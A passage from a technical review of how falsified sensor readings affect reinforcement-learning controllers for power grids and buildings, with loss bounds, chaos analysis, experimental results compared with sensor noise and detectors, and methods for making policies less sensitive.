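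Huisman and colleagues avoid this trade-off for linear controllers. They rewrite a given controller so that its internal state includes part of the plant's state. Without disturbances, noise or false readings, every version produces the same behaviour, but the versions differ in how far undetected false readings can push the plant. They choose the version with the smallest bound on the states the plant can reach under such readings, and demonstrate the method on a simulated four-tank process. The method relies on the matrices of a linear controller. Wu and colleagues warn that a neural policy trained under a strict slope limit may no longer reproduce the actions it should learn, and would then perform worse even on correct readings.

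## The case that most changed actions do little harm

Smoothing a policy can reduce its performance, which is worthwhile only if the action changes it prevents would have done harm, and many would not. Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014) explain why in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, where they discuss how accurately a learning program has to estimate Q. If the action gap is small, the program easily confuses the two actions but loses little by choosing the wrong one. If the gap is large, a wrong choice does more harm but is less likely. The same reasoning applies to sensor errors, because a small error can flip the action only where the two actions have almost the same value.

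### A bound on the loss

Let $a$ be the best action in the true state $s$, and let $b$ be the action that the policy chooses from the false readings $s+\delta$, where $\delta$ has size at most $d$. Suppose that the policy always picks the action with the largest Q, that its Q values are exact, and that they have Lipschitz constant $L_Q$. The loss from choosing $b$ is

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = [Q(s,a) - Q(s+\delta,a)] + [Q(s+\delta,a) - Q(s+\delta,b)] + [Q(s+\delta,b) - Q(s,b)] .$$

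The middle bracket is zero or negative, because $b$ is the best action at $s+\delta$. Each of the other two is at most $L_Q d$, so one wrong decision loses at most $2L_Q d$ in value. This bound is a rearrangement of the inequality for the guaranteed flip distance. The smaller the error needed to flip an action, the harder the flip is to detect and the less value it can lose.

For the total loss, let $V(s)$ be the value of the best action in $s$, and let $s_t$ and $b_t$ be the states and actions that follow when the readings are false. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so the one-step losses add up exactly:

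$$\text{total loss} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t} \gamma^t\,[V(s_t) - Q(s_t,b_t)] \;\leq\; \frac{2L_Q d}{1-\gamma} .$$

In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) apply this identity to falsified readings and credit it to Kakade and Langford (2002). For γ = 0.99, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100, so an error at every step can reduce the return by at most 100 times as much as an error at one step.

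In the single-sensor capacitor example, the gap shrinks by 0.1 for every 0.001 p.u. drop in voltage. If each action's value accounts for half of that change, $L_Q$ is 50 per p.u. The largest undetected error calculated earlier was 5.8σ, or 0.0058 p.u., so the loss from one wrong decision is at most 2 × 50 × 0.0058 = 0.58. If every decision is wrong, the total loss is at most 58 with γ = 0.99, and at most 14 over a day of 24 hourly decisions.

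Typical losses are much smaller than these limits. A constant error of 0.0058 p.u. moves the switching point by that amount, so the controller chooses wrongly only when the voltage is between the true point and the shifted one. If voltages are spread evenly over the permitted band, this happens 5.8% of the time. The average loss in those cases is 0.29, half the maximum, because the loss falls to zero at the true switching point. Averaged over all decisions, the loss is 0.017, for a total of 1.7 instead of 58. Halving the error halves the number of wrong decisions and their average loss, which cuts the total to a quarter.

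Farahmand and colleagues use two constants, $c$ and $\zeta$, to limit how common small gaps are. At most a share $c\,\varepsilon^{\zeta}$ of states have a positive gap no larger than $\varepsilon$. Only states with a gap of up to $2L_Q d$ can flip to a worse action, so the average loss per decision is at most $c\,(2L_Q d)^{1+\zeta}$. In the capacitor example, $\zeta = 1$.

### Why counting changed actions is misleading

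A policy that errs in 99% of states, each with an action gap of 0.01, loses about 0.01 per decision, while one that errs in 1% of states, each with a gap of 5, loses five times as much. In the building simulator CityLearn, perturbations changed about 99% of a controller's actions with little effect. Training that counts all wrong actions equally can produce surprisingly bad policies, so Farahmand and colleagues weight each mistake by its action gap.

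A few decisions can account for much of the harm. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the criticality of a moment as the expected drop in reward if the agent takes a given number of random actions starting then. For an agent playing the Atari game Beamrider, the 5% of decisions with the smallest safety margins accounted for 47% of the losses, or about 17 times as much loss per decision as the rest. This supports the view that most changed actions matter little, but an adversary who can choose the moment could do far more damage than average.

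### Smooth values instead of a smooth policy

The loss bound depends on how quickly the values of the actions change with the state of the plant, not on the policy's flip distance or Lipschitz constant. Engineers can sometimes influence this rate without changing the network. For example, if a local regulator corrects a wrong capacitor setting after a minute instead of leaving it until the next hourly decision, each flip does only about a sixtieth of the harm, though the flip distance stays the same. A shorter control interval also reduces the harm per flip without changing the flip distance.

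Bounds based on the policy's smoothness can miss this entirely. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, prove that the loss is at most

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}$$

times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. For a policy that always gives one definite action, any flip counts as a change of 1. With γ = 0.99 the bound is then 19,802 $R_{\max}$, although no two policies can differ by more than 200 $R_{\max}$ in total reward. Their result is useful for policies that choose actions at random with smoothly changing probabilities, but it cannot distinguish a harmless flip from a disastrous one.

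Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, give a similar bound that includes the difference in value between the plant's best and worst states. If every state is worth about the same, a wrong action now has little effect on later rewards. They trained policies for simulated robots to avoid very low total rewards, without requiring the policies to be smooth. These policies withstood perturbed observations better than those trained with the standard methods they compared. This is some evidence that shaping the outcomes can help, though the bound gives no information about a changed action in a deterministic policy.

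### Errors in the learned values

The loss bound requires exact Q values, and a trained network has only estimates. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, repeating the derivation gives

$$\text{loss per step} \leq 2L_Q d + 2\varepsilon .$$

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the extra term allows a further loss of 20 in total, even for tiny perturbations. Some of this loss may also occur with correct readings, since a policy that follows wrong values makes mistakes. But under perturbation, ε must be the largest error at any reading the perturbation can produce, including any in the narrow regions described earlier where estimates are badly wrong. In such a region, the network may give two actions nearly equal values when the true gap is large. Bellemare and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the classical Q function is inadequate for producing reliable policies in practice.

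An engineer therefore cannot confirm that a changed action is harmless from the gap between the network's learned values for the two actions. A better test, which does not use those values, is to run both actions in a simulator from the true state and compare the total rewards.

*Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025) gives a bound of similar form for a controller that plans with a wrong model and sees only part of the plant's state. That bound needs a Lipschitz constant only for the approximate value function, which an engineer can examine directly, unlike the true value function. However, the bound limits the loss from model errors, so it does not replace the bound for falsified readings.

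Some policies, such as Akter and Nazaripouya's, do not choose the action with the largest Q, and a policy trained by copying recorded decisions may never have had a value function. The middle bracket in the derivation can then be positive. If the chosen action's value is always within κ of the best action's for the readings the policy receives, the loss per step is at most $2L_Q d + \kappa$. But κ has to cover false readings too, including combinations of voltages that never occurred in training, and nothing guarantees that the gap is small for those.

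### Damage that the reward leaves out

A changed action, a loss of reward and physical damage are separate things. The bound covers only the reward, which accounts for equipment wear, lost supply or discomfort only if the designer included penalties for them.

Suppose a sensor error repeatedly moves the reading back and forth across a capacitor's switching point. The voltage may stay inside the permitted band, so a reward based on voltage alone would record almost no loss. But a controller that acts every four seconds could operate the switch up to 21,600 times a day, compared with at most 24 for one that acts hourly. A switching penalty like Akter and Nazaripouya's includes the resulting wear in the Q values, but the penalty has to be large enough to reflect the real harm. If each operation does 2 units of harm and the penalty is only 0.1, the loss bound leaves out 1.9 units for every unnecessary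 operation.

Young and Pugeault (2026) note in *GIFT* that the standard reward for a simulated walking humanoid depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso. The reward does not require the policy to control the other joints precisely, so their movements can differ widely between runs with almost the same reward. A similarly incomplete reward for a feeder could leave a battery's wear or a transformer's loading uncontrolled.

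Protective devices cause a different problem, because they turn a small deviation into a large loss. For example, a relay might open a line when its current exceeds 400 A. Charging a battery adds 6 A and earns a reward of 0.5, while an outage carries a penalty of 50. The true current is 395 A, but a meter with σ = 1 A reads 393 A, an error of only 2σ. Based on that reading, charging would bring the current to 399 A, so the policy starts charging. The actual current rises to 401 A and trips the relay. The value of charging drops by 50 as the true current passes 394 A, so Q jumps there and no finite $L_Q$ exists.

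A safety margin solves this problem without a smoother network. If the largest undetected error is 5.8 A, the controller can refuse to charge whenever the reading is above 388.2 A. No undetected error can then trip the relay, but the controller forgoes 0.5 each time it refuses when the true current would have allowed charging. To set this margin, the engineer has to know about the relay and its limit. If the training simulator omits the relay, neither the policy's training nor the reward calculated in that simulator will account for the outage.

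### Perturbations repeated at every step

The argument that losses are small on average depends on how often the plant is near a switching point. Repeated false readings can change this, because the states in the loss formula are the ones the plant reaches under falsification, and an adversary may push it toward states where mistakes are costly. Chen and colleagues limit the resulting shift in how often the plant visits each state to

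$$\frac{\gamma L_P L_\pi r}{2(1-\gamma)} ,$$

where $r$ is the largest error at any sensor, and $L_P$ and $L_\pi$ limit how quickly the plant's transitions change with the action and the policy's action probabilities with the readings. With γ = 0.99 this is 49.5 $L_P L_\pi r$. The policy's smoothness therefore matters to the average loss, even though it does not appear in the worst-case bound. They add that continuous control tasks often violate the assumption about $L_P$.

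In their experiment with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the harm depended heavily on which reading was changed and by how much. They added a constant offset to one reading at a time throughout each run and averaged the reward over 20 runs. The robot scored 3,548 without an offset and 3,584 with an offset of 0.4 in the torso angle, but the same offset in the torso's angular velocity reduced the score to 415, a loss of 88%. An angular velocity offset of 0.2 reduced the score by only 152 points, about a twentieth of the loss at 0.4, so testing only the smaller offset would have made the controller look safer than it was.

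### When small errors grow

A single false reading can also have lasting effects if the controlled plant amplifies small differences. The maximal Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures this amplification. Two runs that start a tiny distance apart are separated by about $e^{\lambda t}$ times that distance after $t$ steps, until the limits of the plant stop the growth. The runs converge if λ is negative. In a plant whose states stay within bounds, a positive λ is the usual sign of chaos, in which nearby runs eventually have little in common. According to *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026), state predictions become effectively meaningless beyond a horizon of about 1/λ.

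The exponent λ also affects whether the loss bound applies. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, show that if λ is below −ln γ, later rewards are discounted faster than an error grows, and the value function of a smooth policy in a smooth deterministic plant is Lipschitz continuous. For γ = 0.99, this threshold is 0.01005 per step. Above it, they can guarantee only that a change of size $d$ alters the value by at most a constant times $d^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha = -\ln\gamma/\lambda$. For λ = 0.1, α is about 0.1, and making the error ten times smaller reduces this bound by only 21%.

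One of their examples shows that such losses are possible. The state is a number between −1 and 1, the cost at each step is the state's distance from zero, and the policy multiplies the state by a constant at each step. With a constant of 1.1, a state of exactly zero stays there at no cost. A single false reading of 0.0001 starts a deviation that reaches the limit after 97 steps. With γ = 0.99, the total cost is 42, compared with 100 for a plant that is always at the limit. A false reading of 0.00001 still gives a total cost of 33. This policy is poor, since multiplying by zero would return the state to zero immediately, but a learned policy might behave similarly in some part of its range.

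Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured exponents for trained policies on seven simulated control tasks. The tasks were to move a point mass to a target, balance a pole on a cart, swing the pole up, make a two-legged walker stand, walk and run, and make a cheetah-like robot run. They trained three policies with each of three learning methods. For 1,000 steps, they tracked differences that began at 0.0001. Without control, every task had an exponent of zero, so the positive values came from the policies.

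Soft Actor-Critic and TD3 gave negative exponents on the three simple tasks and positive ones on the four walking and running tasks. The third method, Dreamer V3, which learns a model of its environment, gave positive exponents on all seven.

| Task | Exponent (Dreamer V3) | Steps for an error to grow tenfold | Average reward | Did rewards diverge too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.0326 | 71 | 870 | No |
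| Pole balancing | 0.0249 | 92 | 979 | No |
| Pole swing-up | 0.0149 | 155 | 781 | No |
| Walker, standing | 0.1688 | 14 | 973 | Yes |
| Walker, walking | 0.1614 | 14 | 949 | Yes |
| Walker, running | 0.1345 | 17 | 646 | Yes |
| Cheetah, running | 0.0337 | 68 | 738 | Yes |

Diverging states therefore did not always mean lost reward. On the simple tasks, the states diverged but stayed within a region where all of them earned high rewards. On the other four, the sequences of rewards diverged as well, and some runs lost a great deal of reward. In one test with Soft Actor-Critic, changing the walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different behaviour after about 50 steps and a different total reward. Yet the standing task, which had the highest exponent, had an average reward of 973. A high average does not rule out the rare failures that an adversary would look for.

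Every exponent in the table exceeds 0.01005, so with γ = 0.99, Wang and colleagues' guarantee of a finite Lipschitz constant would not cover any of these policies. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) describes positive exponents as typical of many continuous-control environments. Value functions are probably also harder to learn in such environments, so the assumption of accurate Q values is weakest where the plant amplifies errors most.

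Young and Pugeault (2026) fine-tuned policies to follow the best of their own recorded runs. For Soft Actor-Critic on six walker and humanoid tasks, this reduced the exponents from 0.043–0.206 to 0.003–0.011. The average reward for the walking task barely changed, from 975.7 to 974.4, so the original divergence had almost no effect on average reward there. The humanoids' reward rose by 9% on average, because the original policies sometimes made the robot fall over. Most of that gain came from the running task, where the result varied widely between training runs. Another learning method, PPO, had mixed results. Its humanoid policies were stable even before fine-tuning, with low exponents, but received less than a tenth of the possible reward.

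None of these tasks involves a power grid, but a feeder probably resembles the simple tasks more than the walking robots. Its voltages depend mainly on the present loads and device settings, so they return to normal soon after the controller corrects a wrong capacitor setting. The effects of a wrong battery action last longer. If a false reading makes the controller discharge the battery in the afternoon, that energy is unavailable during the evening peak, even if every later reading is correct.

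## What experiments on grid and building controllers show

Researchers have perturbed the sensor readings of learned controllers on simulated grids and in a simulated building, and most report serious harm. Such a result shows a gap in the alarms only if the perturbation could have passed for sensor noise. To judge that, one needs the size of the perturbation relative to the sensor noise, a comparison with random noise of the same size, and a test against a detector with a tolerable rate of false alarms.

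### Voltage and topology control

Chen, Arnold and colleagues ran one of the early experiments in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021). Their policies set the power of generators, inverters and batteries on a toy grid with six buses (connection points) and on a standard 39-bus test grid. They trained the policies with two common methods, PPO and A2C, and compared them with model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the grid to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first and then plans again. The reward subtracts points for energy losses, overloaded lines and voltages outside their limits, so a value closer to zero is better. The perturbation limit was 0.05 in normalised readings, and the random noise had the same total size. The table gives average rewards over 200 test samples.

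| Grid and controller | Correct readings | Random noise | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-bus, PPO | −0.13 | −3.11 | −5.91 |
| 6-bus, A2C | −0.31 | −0.76 | −3.06 |
| 6-bus, MPC | −0.67 | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| 39-bus, PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| 39-bus, A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |
| 39-bus, MPC | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |

On the 6-bus grid, PPO was the best controller with correct readings and by far the worst with noisy ones. Random noise alone caused about half of its worst-case loss. If the plant's sensors were normally that noisy, engineers would notice the problem within days, even if no data were falsified. If the noise is much larger than normal, a consistency check might catch it. The result is therefore weak evidence of a sensitivity that stays hidden in ordinary operation.

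The A2C policy on the same grid is a better example, because it did about as well as MPC under random noise but had a worst-case reward of −3.06, compared with −0.73 for MPC. This matches the 100-sensor example, where a coordinated change has a larger effect than random noise, which mostly cancels out.

The 39-bus results are harder to interpret because the PPO policy was probably poorly trained. With correct readings, its penalties were twice those of MPC, and random noise improved its performance by more than the scatter between 200 independent samples would explain. In the worst case, MPC's penalties also rose on this grid, by 73%, but those of the learned policies rose more than fivefold.

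In one 24-hour test on the 6-bus grid, perturbed readings led the PPO policy to charge a battery during peak demand, and a line was overloaded for more than eight hours. Some commands were much less sensitive to the perturbations. On the 39-bus grid, the commands that set the active power of two generators hardly changed.

Chen and colleagues also tested topology control, in which a policy switches lines and rearranges their connections at substations to keep the grid running. The average reward fell from 202 to 169 with random noise and to 42 in the worst case, and the average survival time fell from 17.9 steps to 14.4 and 4.9. (The published spread of the survival times cannot be right. It gives the noisy runs a standard deviation of 495 steps, but 200 runs with a mean of 14.4 cannot have one above about 204.)

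The best few actions in this task had very similar Q values, so small perturbations could easily change which one the controller chose. Under the loss bound, swapping two actions of nearly equal value should do little harm. But the grid failed much sooner under perturbation, so the network's values were probably wrong at the perturbed readings, or the perturbations did more than swap actions of nearly equal value.

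Other work from the same period supports these findings. The review by Zhang and colleagues cites a result in which small perturbations significantly affected learned topology control. Zheng, Yan and colleagues also examined a topology controller in 2021, but according to Chen and colleagues, the threat they found required full use of the network's weights.

Chen and colleagues did not run a bad-data detector. They assumed that a small perturbation would escape detection, but small size alone does not guarantee this. If the reported demand at a bus rises by 5% while the readings on the lines that supply it stay the same, the reported power no longer balances, and state estimation would leave a residual.

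### Emergency load shedding

After a short circuit on a transmission grid, the voltage may stay low until the operator disconnects some customers. Wan, Zeng and Sun (2022), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control*, studied policies that set how much load to disconnect on a simulated 39-bus grid. Their inputs are the voltage at four buses and the remaining load at three, over several recent time steps. The voltage has to return to 0.95 p.u. within four seconds.

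One experiment compared perturbations that only disturbed the action with others that pushed the policy toward disconnecting no customers. Both kinds had the same average size, 0.060. The first kind lowered the average reward from −2,301 to between −5,719 and −9,539 but barely affected the voltage, which was below the recovery standard 0.9% of the time instead of 0.7%. The second kind lowered the reward to between −17,202 and −27,158, and the voltage was below the standard 27% to 39% of the time. The harm to the voltage therefore depended on which action replaced the right one, which an average over random changes of action would not have shown.

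Perturbations calculated for one network also harmed two others that had learned the same task by different methods, so keeping a network's weights secret does not fully protect it.

Wan and colleagues also tried correcting the inputs by replacing the latest readings with earlier ones from the same window, or by exchanging the two. Against the most damaging perturbation, replacement cut the time below the standard from 39% to 16%, and exchange cut it to 3%. When the readings were correct, the method made the reward about 5% worse. The method doesn't raise alarms, so it has no false-alarm rate to compare with a detector's.

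The experiments did not test random noise or a consistency check. A check would be difficult to use here. A CUSUM that needs several minutes of readings is too slow when the voltage has to recover in four seconds. The short circuit also produces large residuals unless the detector's model includes it, so a threshold tuned to normal operation would raise an alarm in every emergency, whether the readings were true or false.

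### A battery in one building

The most informative experiments on detection were run in CityLearn, a simulator that uses recorded weather and electricity consumption. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) trained policies to charge and discharge one home's battery. Each policy acts once an hour based on 31 inputs, including the weather, weather forecasts, electricity prices and the battery's charge. The results are relative to the same home without a learned controller, so a consumption of 0.88 means the policy cut consumption by 12%.

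In the first test, the PPO policy chose among 20 levels of charging and discharging. Perturbations changed about 99% of its actions, but consumption rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. This is the clearest support for the view that most changed actions do little harm, although the increase erased a quarter of the owner's saving. Ramping, the hour-to-hour change in the home's demand on the grid, rose from 1.09 to 1.27, which would matter more to a grid operator than the owner's bill.

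A related thesis, Broda-Milian's *The ART of CityLearn* (2024), comes closest to measuring how small a perturbation can change a controller's action. For each hour of a test run, Broda-Milian searched for the smallest perturbation that did so. Across the hours, the largest change to any one reading averaged 0.027 of that reading's range, with a standard deviation of 0.034 and a maximum of 0.41. The size of a change cannot be negative, so a standard deviation above the mean implies a skewed distribution, and in most hours the change was probably smaller than average. The search may also have missed smaller perturbations that would have changed the action.

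This search changed every action, but it switched charging to discharging, or the reverse, in only 7.5% of hours. On average, the new action was two or three levels away from the original.

The harm was much greater when the perturbations were designed to reverse the battery. The next table shows results at a limit of 0.05 for the PPO policy, which has discrete actions, and for a Soft Actor-Critic policy, which sets the battery's power continuously.

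| Policy and aim of the perturbation | Consumption | Daily peaks | Hours with charging reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete, any change | 0.89 | 0.92 | 4.2% |
| Discrete, reversal | 0.96 | 1.14 | 26% |
| Continuous, any change | 1.02 | 1.11 | 27% |
| Continuous, reversal | 1.24 | 1.93 | 96% |

Under the worst of these perturbations, the home used 24% more electricity with the continuous policy than with no learned controller, and its daily peaks nearly doubled. The discrete policy still saved a little electricity.

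Broda-Milian and colleagues then lowered the limit to 0.03 for most readings, and further for some, until the perturbed data looked plausible. Consumption rose by 0.085, or nearly 10%, for Soft Actor-Critic and by 0.104 for a PPO policy with continuous actions, but by only 0.025 for the discrete PPO policy. They conclude that discrete actions make a controller more robust without worsening its normal performance. The evidence is only suggestive, because the continuous PPO policy needed a different reward function and 80 times as much training. Ramping, however, rose more for the discrete policy (0.142) than for Soft Actor-Critic (0.123).

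The perturbed readings at this lower limit passed a test that compares the distribution of a year's readings with that in normal operation. But the same test applied to the differences between successive readings left practically no doubt that the readings had been perturbed. This makes sense for a quantity that changes slowly. If the outdoor temperature spans 30 °C over the year, a limit of 0.03 corresponds to 0.9 °C, and a perturbation that changes sign from one hour to the next can add 1.8 °C to the hourly change.

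An alarm based on single differences would be much less effective, because 97.6% of them were within the normal range. The test also used the true readings for comparison, whereas a plant has only data from earlier years with different weather. Neither version predicts a reading from a physical model or sets a threshold from a false-alarm target, so these results are weak evidence of how an ordinary consistency check would perform.

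Random noise had no significant effect on the home's consumption at any size tested, up to 0.2 of each reading's range. The noise had to be almost ten times as large as a coordinated perturbation to change a similar share of actions. The earlier theory gives about the same ratio. For 31 inputs of equal weight and noise spread evenly between its limits, the typical effect of the noise is √(3 × 31), or 9.6, times smaller than that of a coordinated perturbation with the same limits. The close match is partly luck, because the inputs don't have equal weights.

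CityLearn may understate the harm to a real grid. Broda-Milian found that perturbing only the hours with the highest estimated values did no more damage than perturbing the same number of hours at random. This is because the simulated grid has unlimited capacity, so no hour is critical. A real feeder has a capacity limit, and many batteries charging at the wrong moment could exceed it.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

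Newer experiments use larger plants and more realistic data, but the sizes of their perturbations vary greatly. Chung and Zhang tested their voltage controller on a 123-bus feeder over 50 simulated days. With correct readings, voltages were outside the permitted band 650 times, and the average reward was −7.11. One kind of worst-case perturbation raised the number of violations to 3,000 and lowered the reward to −23.34. Another caused 5,437 violations but lowered the reward only to −19.96.

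The experiment allowed each voltage reading to change by up to 0.1, apparently in per unit, so a voltage at its nominal value could read as low as 0.90 or as high as 1.10. This limit equals the full width of the permitted band. Chung and Zhang chose it to challenge the controller without creating unrealistic states. They did not test random noise or a detector. They also mention a study by Wang and Pal, which looked for the smallest change in inverter control settings that makes a microgrid (a small grid that can run on its own) unstable. Because that study changed control settings, it does not show how sensitive a policy is to its readings.

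*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) describes even larger errors. Its controllers turn wind turbines slightly away from the wind so that their wakes miss the turbines behind them. Under the worst sensor errors, two controllers produced 32% and 39% less power than the baseline. A third, which had trained against increasingly capable adversaries, still produced 8% more. In one case, the false reading showed a rear turbine producing no power. Comparing that reading with the wind speed or with neighbouring turbines should expose the error immediately.

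Errors in a few readings can also cause much of the harm, and the harm can continue after the errors stop. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), a second learned agent perturbed the readings of a controller on a 14-bus grid. The power-line readings and the load at one substation were the most vulnerable, so those sensors would be the first to protect. In one example, performance declined for about 190 steps and took about 110 more to recover.

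The one experiment that takes its noise from real sensor specifications is reassuring for the conditions it tested. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues, 2026) uses the layout of a real grid in northern Germany, with simulated future demand from electric cars and heat pumps. Only 10% of the buses have meters and controllable devices. A classifier decides from the meter readings whether the grid has a voltage or overload problem, and if so, a neural policy reduces generation or consumption. The researchers set the standard deviation of the noise to half of the manufacturer's stated uncertainty.

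The controller reduced the total size of the violations by 98.9% with exact readings and by 98.8% with realistic noise. The noise raised the share of problems the classifier overlooked from 0.3% to 1.2%. Errors in the grid model had a much larger effect. When the line parameters used in training had random errors with a standard deviation of 5%, the reduction fell to 79.6% and the classifier overlooked 9.2% of problems.

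Hoppe and colleagues ran no worst-case test, so the noise result does not show that the controller would withstand falsified readings. Model errors would also affect consistency checks, because a check built on the same inaccurate line parameters would have larger prediction errors and need a higher threshold.

### The limits in noise units

Converting a perturbation limit into noise units requires the sensor's σ, and in these experiments only Hoppe and colleagues tie their limit to one. They take σ to be half the stated uncertainty. By that rule, the 1% accuracy that IEEE 1547-2018 requires of inverters' voltage measurements gives a σ of 0.005 p.u. The random scatter of a good meter is probably smaller, because an accuracy requirement also covers constant calibration errors. The feeder example used a σ of 0.001 p.u.

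Chung and Zhang's limit of 0.1 p.u. is 20σ with the coarser meter and 100σ with the finer one, so the choice of meter hardly matters. A check that tests 123 voltages separately once an hour and allows one false alarm a month in total has a threshold of about 4.4σ, or 0.022 p.u. for the coarser meter. An error of 0.1 p.u. would pass half the time only if the check's predictions had a standard error of about 0.022 p.u., nearly half the distance from nominal voltage to the edge of the permitted band. The experiment shows how much harm large errors can do, but an ordinary check with a reasonable prediction should catch errors of that size unless they are consistent with the grid model.

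When sensor readings are normalised, the physical size of a perturbation depends on the range that the experimenters divided by. The table shows the voltage change that a limit of 0.05 allows under three possible normalisations.

| Normalisation | Limit in p.u. | With σ = 0.005 p.u. | With σ = 0.001 p.u. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range from 0.95 to 1.05 p.u. | 0.005 | 1σ | 5σ |
| Range from 0.8 to 1.2 p.u. | 0.02 | 4σ | 20σ |
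| Fraction of nominal voltage | 0.05 | 10σ | 50σ |

The same published number can therefore correspond to an error well within the noise or to one ten times the alarm threshold. The limit in Chen and colleagues' experiment is also ambiguous, because they describe it both as a bound on the change in each reading and as a bound on the perturbation's total size. If it bounds the total over 25 readings, an evenly spread perturbation changes each reading by only 0.01.

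Chen and colleagues also describe their perturbation as a change of up to 5% in demand and renewable generation. A meter accurate to 1% of its reading has σ = 0.5% by the same rule, so a 5% change is 10σ. But many loads on a real feeder have no meter that the controller can read, so the operator has to estimate them. An error of 5% would be normal in such an estimate.

The limits for the CityLearn home, measured in σ, differ just as much between inputs. If the yearly temperature span is 30 °C and the thermometer is accurate to 0.5 °C, σ is 0.25 °C and a limit of 0.03 is 0.9 °C, or 3.6σ. A check that tests 31 readings separately every hour and raises one false alarm a month in total has a threshold of 4.1σ, so it would usually miss an error of this size. But if the home's hourly consumption ranges up to 8 kWh and is now 1 kWh, a limit of 0.03 is 0.24 kWh. A meter accurate to 1% of its reading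 has σ = 0.005 kWh, so this limit is 48σ.

Some of the 31 inputs are not measurements. Next-day weather forecasts are often wrong by more than 3% of the yearly range, so an error of that size would not stand out. Electricity prices have no measurement noise, and any change to them can be detected by checking the published tariff. Using a single limit for every input makes computation easier, but that limit does not match any single alarm setting.

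In the load-shedding experiment, 0.060 could be the average change per reading or the sum of the changes over all readings. If the readings are in per unit, an average of 0.060 is 12σ for the coarser voltmeter, while a sum of 0.060 over at least seven readings works out to less than 0.009 per reading, or under 2σ.

None of these experiments shows whether a limit of 3% or 5% of a normalised range is above or below sensor noise. The next table lists what each of the main experiments tested.

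| Study | Plant | Perturbation limit | Effect of random noise | Detector | Worst-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 6-bus and 39-bus grids | 0.05, normalised | From none to severe | None | Penalties of learned policies 5 to 45 times as large |
| Wan and colleagues | 39-bus grid, load shedding | 0.060 on average | Not tested | None | Low voltage 39% of the time instead of 0.7% |
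| Broda-Milian and colleagues | One home battery | 0.03 of range for most readings | Not significant up to 0.2 | Tests on a year of data | Consumption up nearly 10% (Soft Actor-Critic) |
| Chung and Zhang | 123-bus feeder | 0.1, apparently p.u. | Not tested | None | Voltage violations up from 650 to 5,437 |
| Hoppe and colleagues | Low-voltage grid | No worst-case test | Almost none | None | Not tested |

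### An experiment that would settle the question

Hoppe and colleagues' grid would suit a decisive experiment because it already has realistic noise and few meters. Engineers would first record each meter's noise in steady operation, including any correlation between meters, and measure how far a grid model's estimates are from the true values. They would then build a consistency check from that model and set its threshold for one false alarm a month. With a reading every 15 minutes, or 35,040 a year, that is one false alarm per 2,920 readings. A year of unperturbed data should produce about 12 false alarms, give or take three or four, which is enough to distinguish a monthly rate from a weekly one.

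The next step would be to calculate, for a large sample of grid states, how far an undetected sensor error can move the controller's command. For a policy with discrete actions, this means comparing its flip distance with the alarm threshold plus the prediction error. The result would be a distribution over states, in noise units, which a single preset limit cannot provide.

Simulations of the whole control loop would then measure the harm, such as minutes of overload, voltages outside the allowed band, switching operations and lost supply. Each worst-case run needs a matching run with random noise of the same size and another with a conventional controller. Without the noise run, a controller that performs badly in general looks like one with a hidden weakness, as PPO might on the 6-bus grid. Neither remedy limits errors that fit the grid model exactly, so these need to be counted separately.

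Finally, the engineers would repeat the runs with the same policy and a better check, then with the original check and a less sensitive policy. If halving the check's prediction error removes most of the harm, better checks are enough for that plant. If substantial harm remains even when the check estimates the true values to within the noise of a single meter, the policy has to change.

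## Ways to make a policy less sensitive, and what they cost

If better checks still allow too much harm, the remaining option is to change the policy. Engineers can penalise sensitivity during training, build a sensitivity limit into the network, choose the most common action across noisy copies of the readings, train on perturbed readings, or restrict when the controller may switch actions. Many of these methods make a policy smoother only at the states encountered in training. To show that the flip distance exceeds the alarm threshold plus the prediction error (5.8σ in the earlier voltage example), an engineer needs a sensitivity limit that holds for all readings.

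### Penalties on changes between nearby states

Training adjusts a network to minimise a loss, so one way to get a smoother policy is to add a term that grows when nearby readings lead to different actions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, whose bound on lost reward appeared earlier, minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{RL} + \lambda \sum_{s} \max_{\|\hat{s}-s\| \le \varepsilon} D\big(\pi(s), \pi(\hat{s})\big) .$$

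Here $\mathcal{L}_{RL}$ is the ordinary training loss, $D$ measures the difference between two actions or sets of action probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For each state in a training batch, the program searches for the nearby reading that changes the action most, then adjusts the network to shrink that change. Wu and colleagues point out that this training provides no certificate, which would be a proven limit on the reward lost under any perturbation of size ε.

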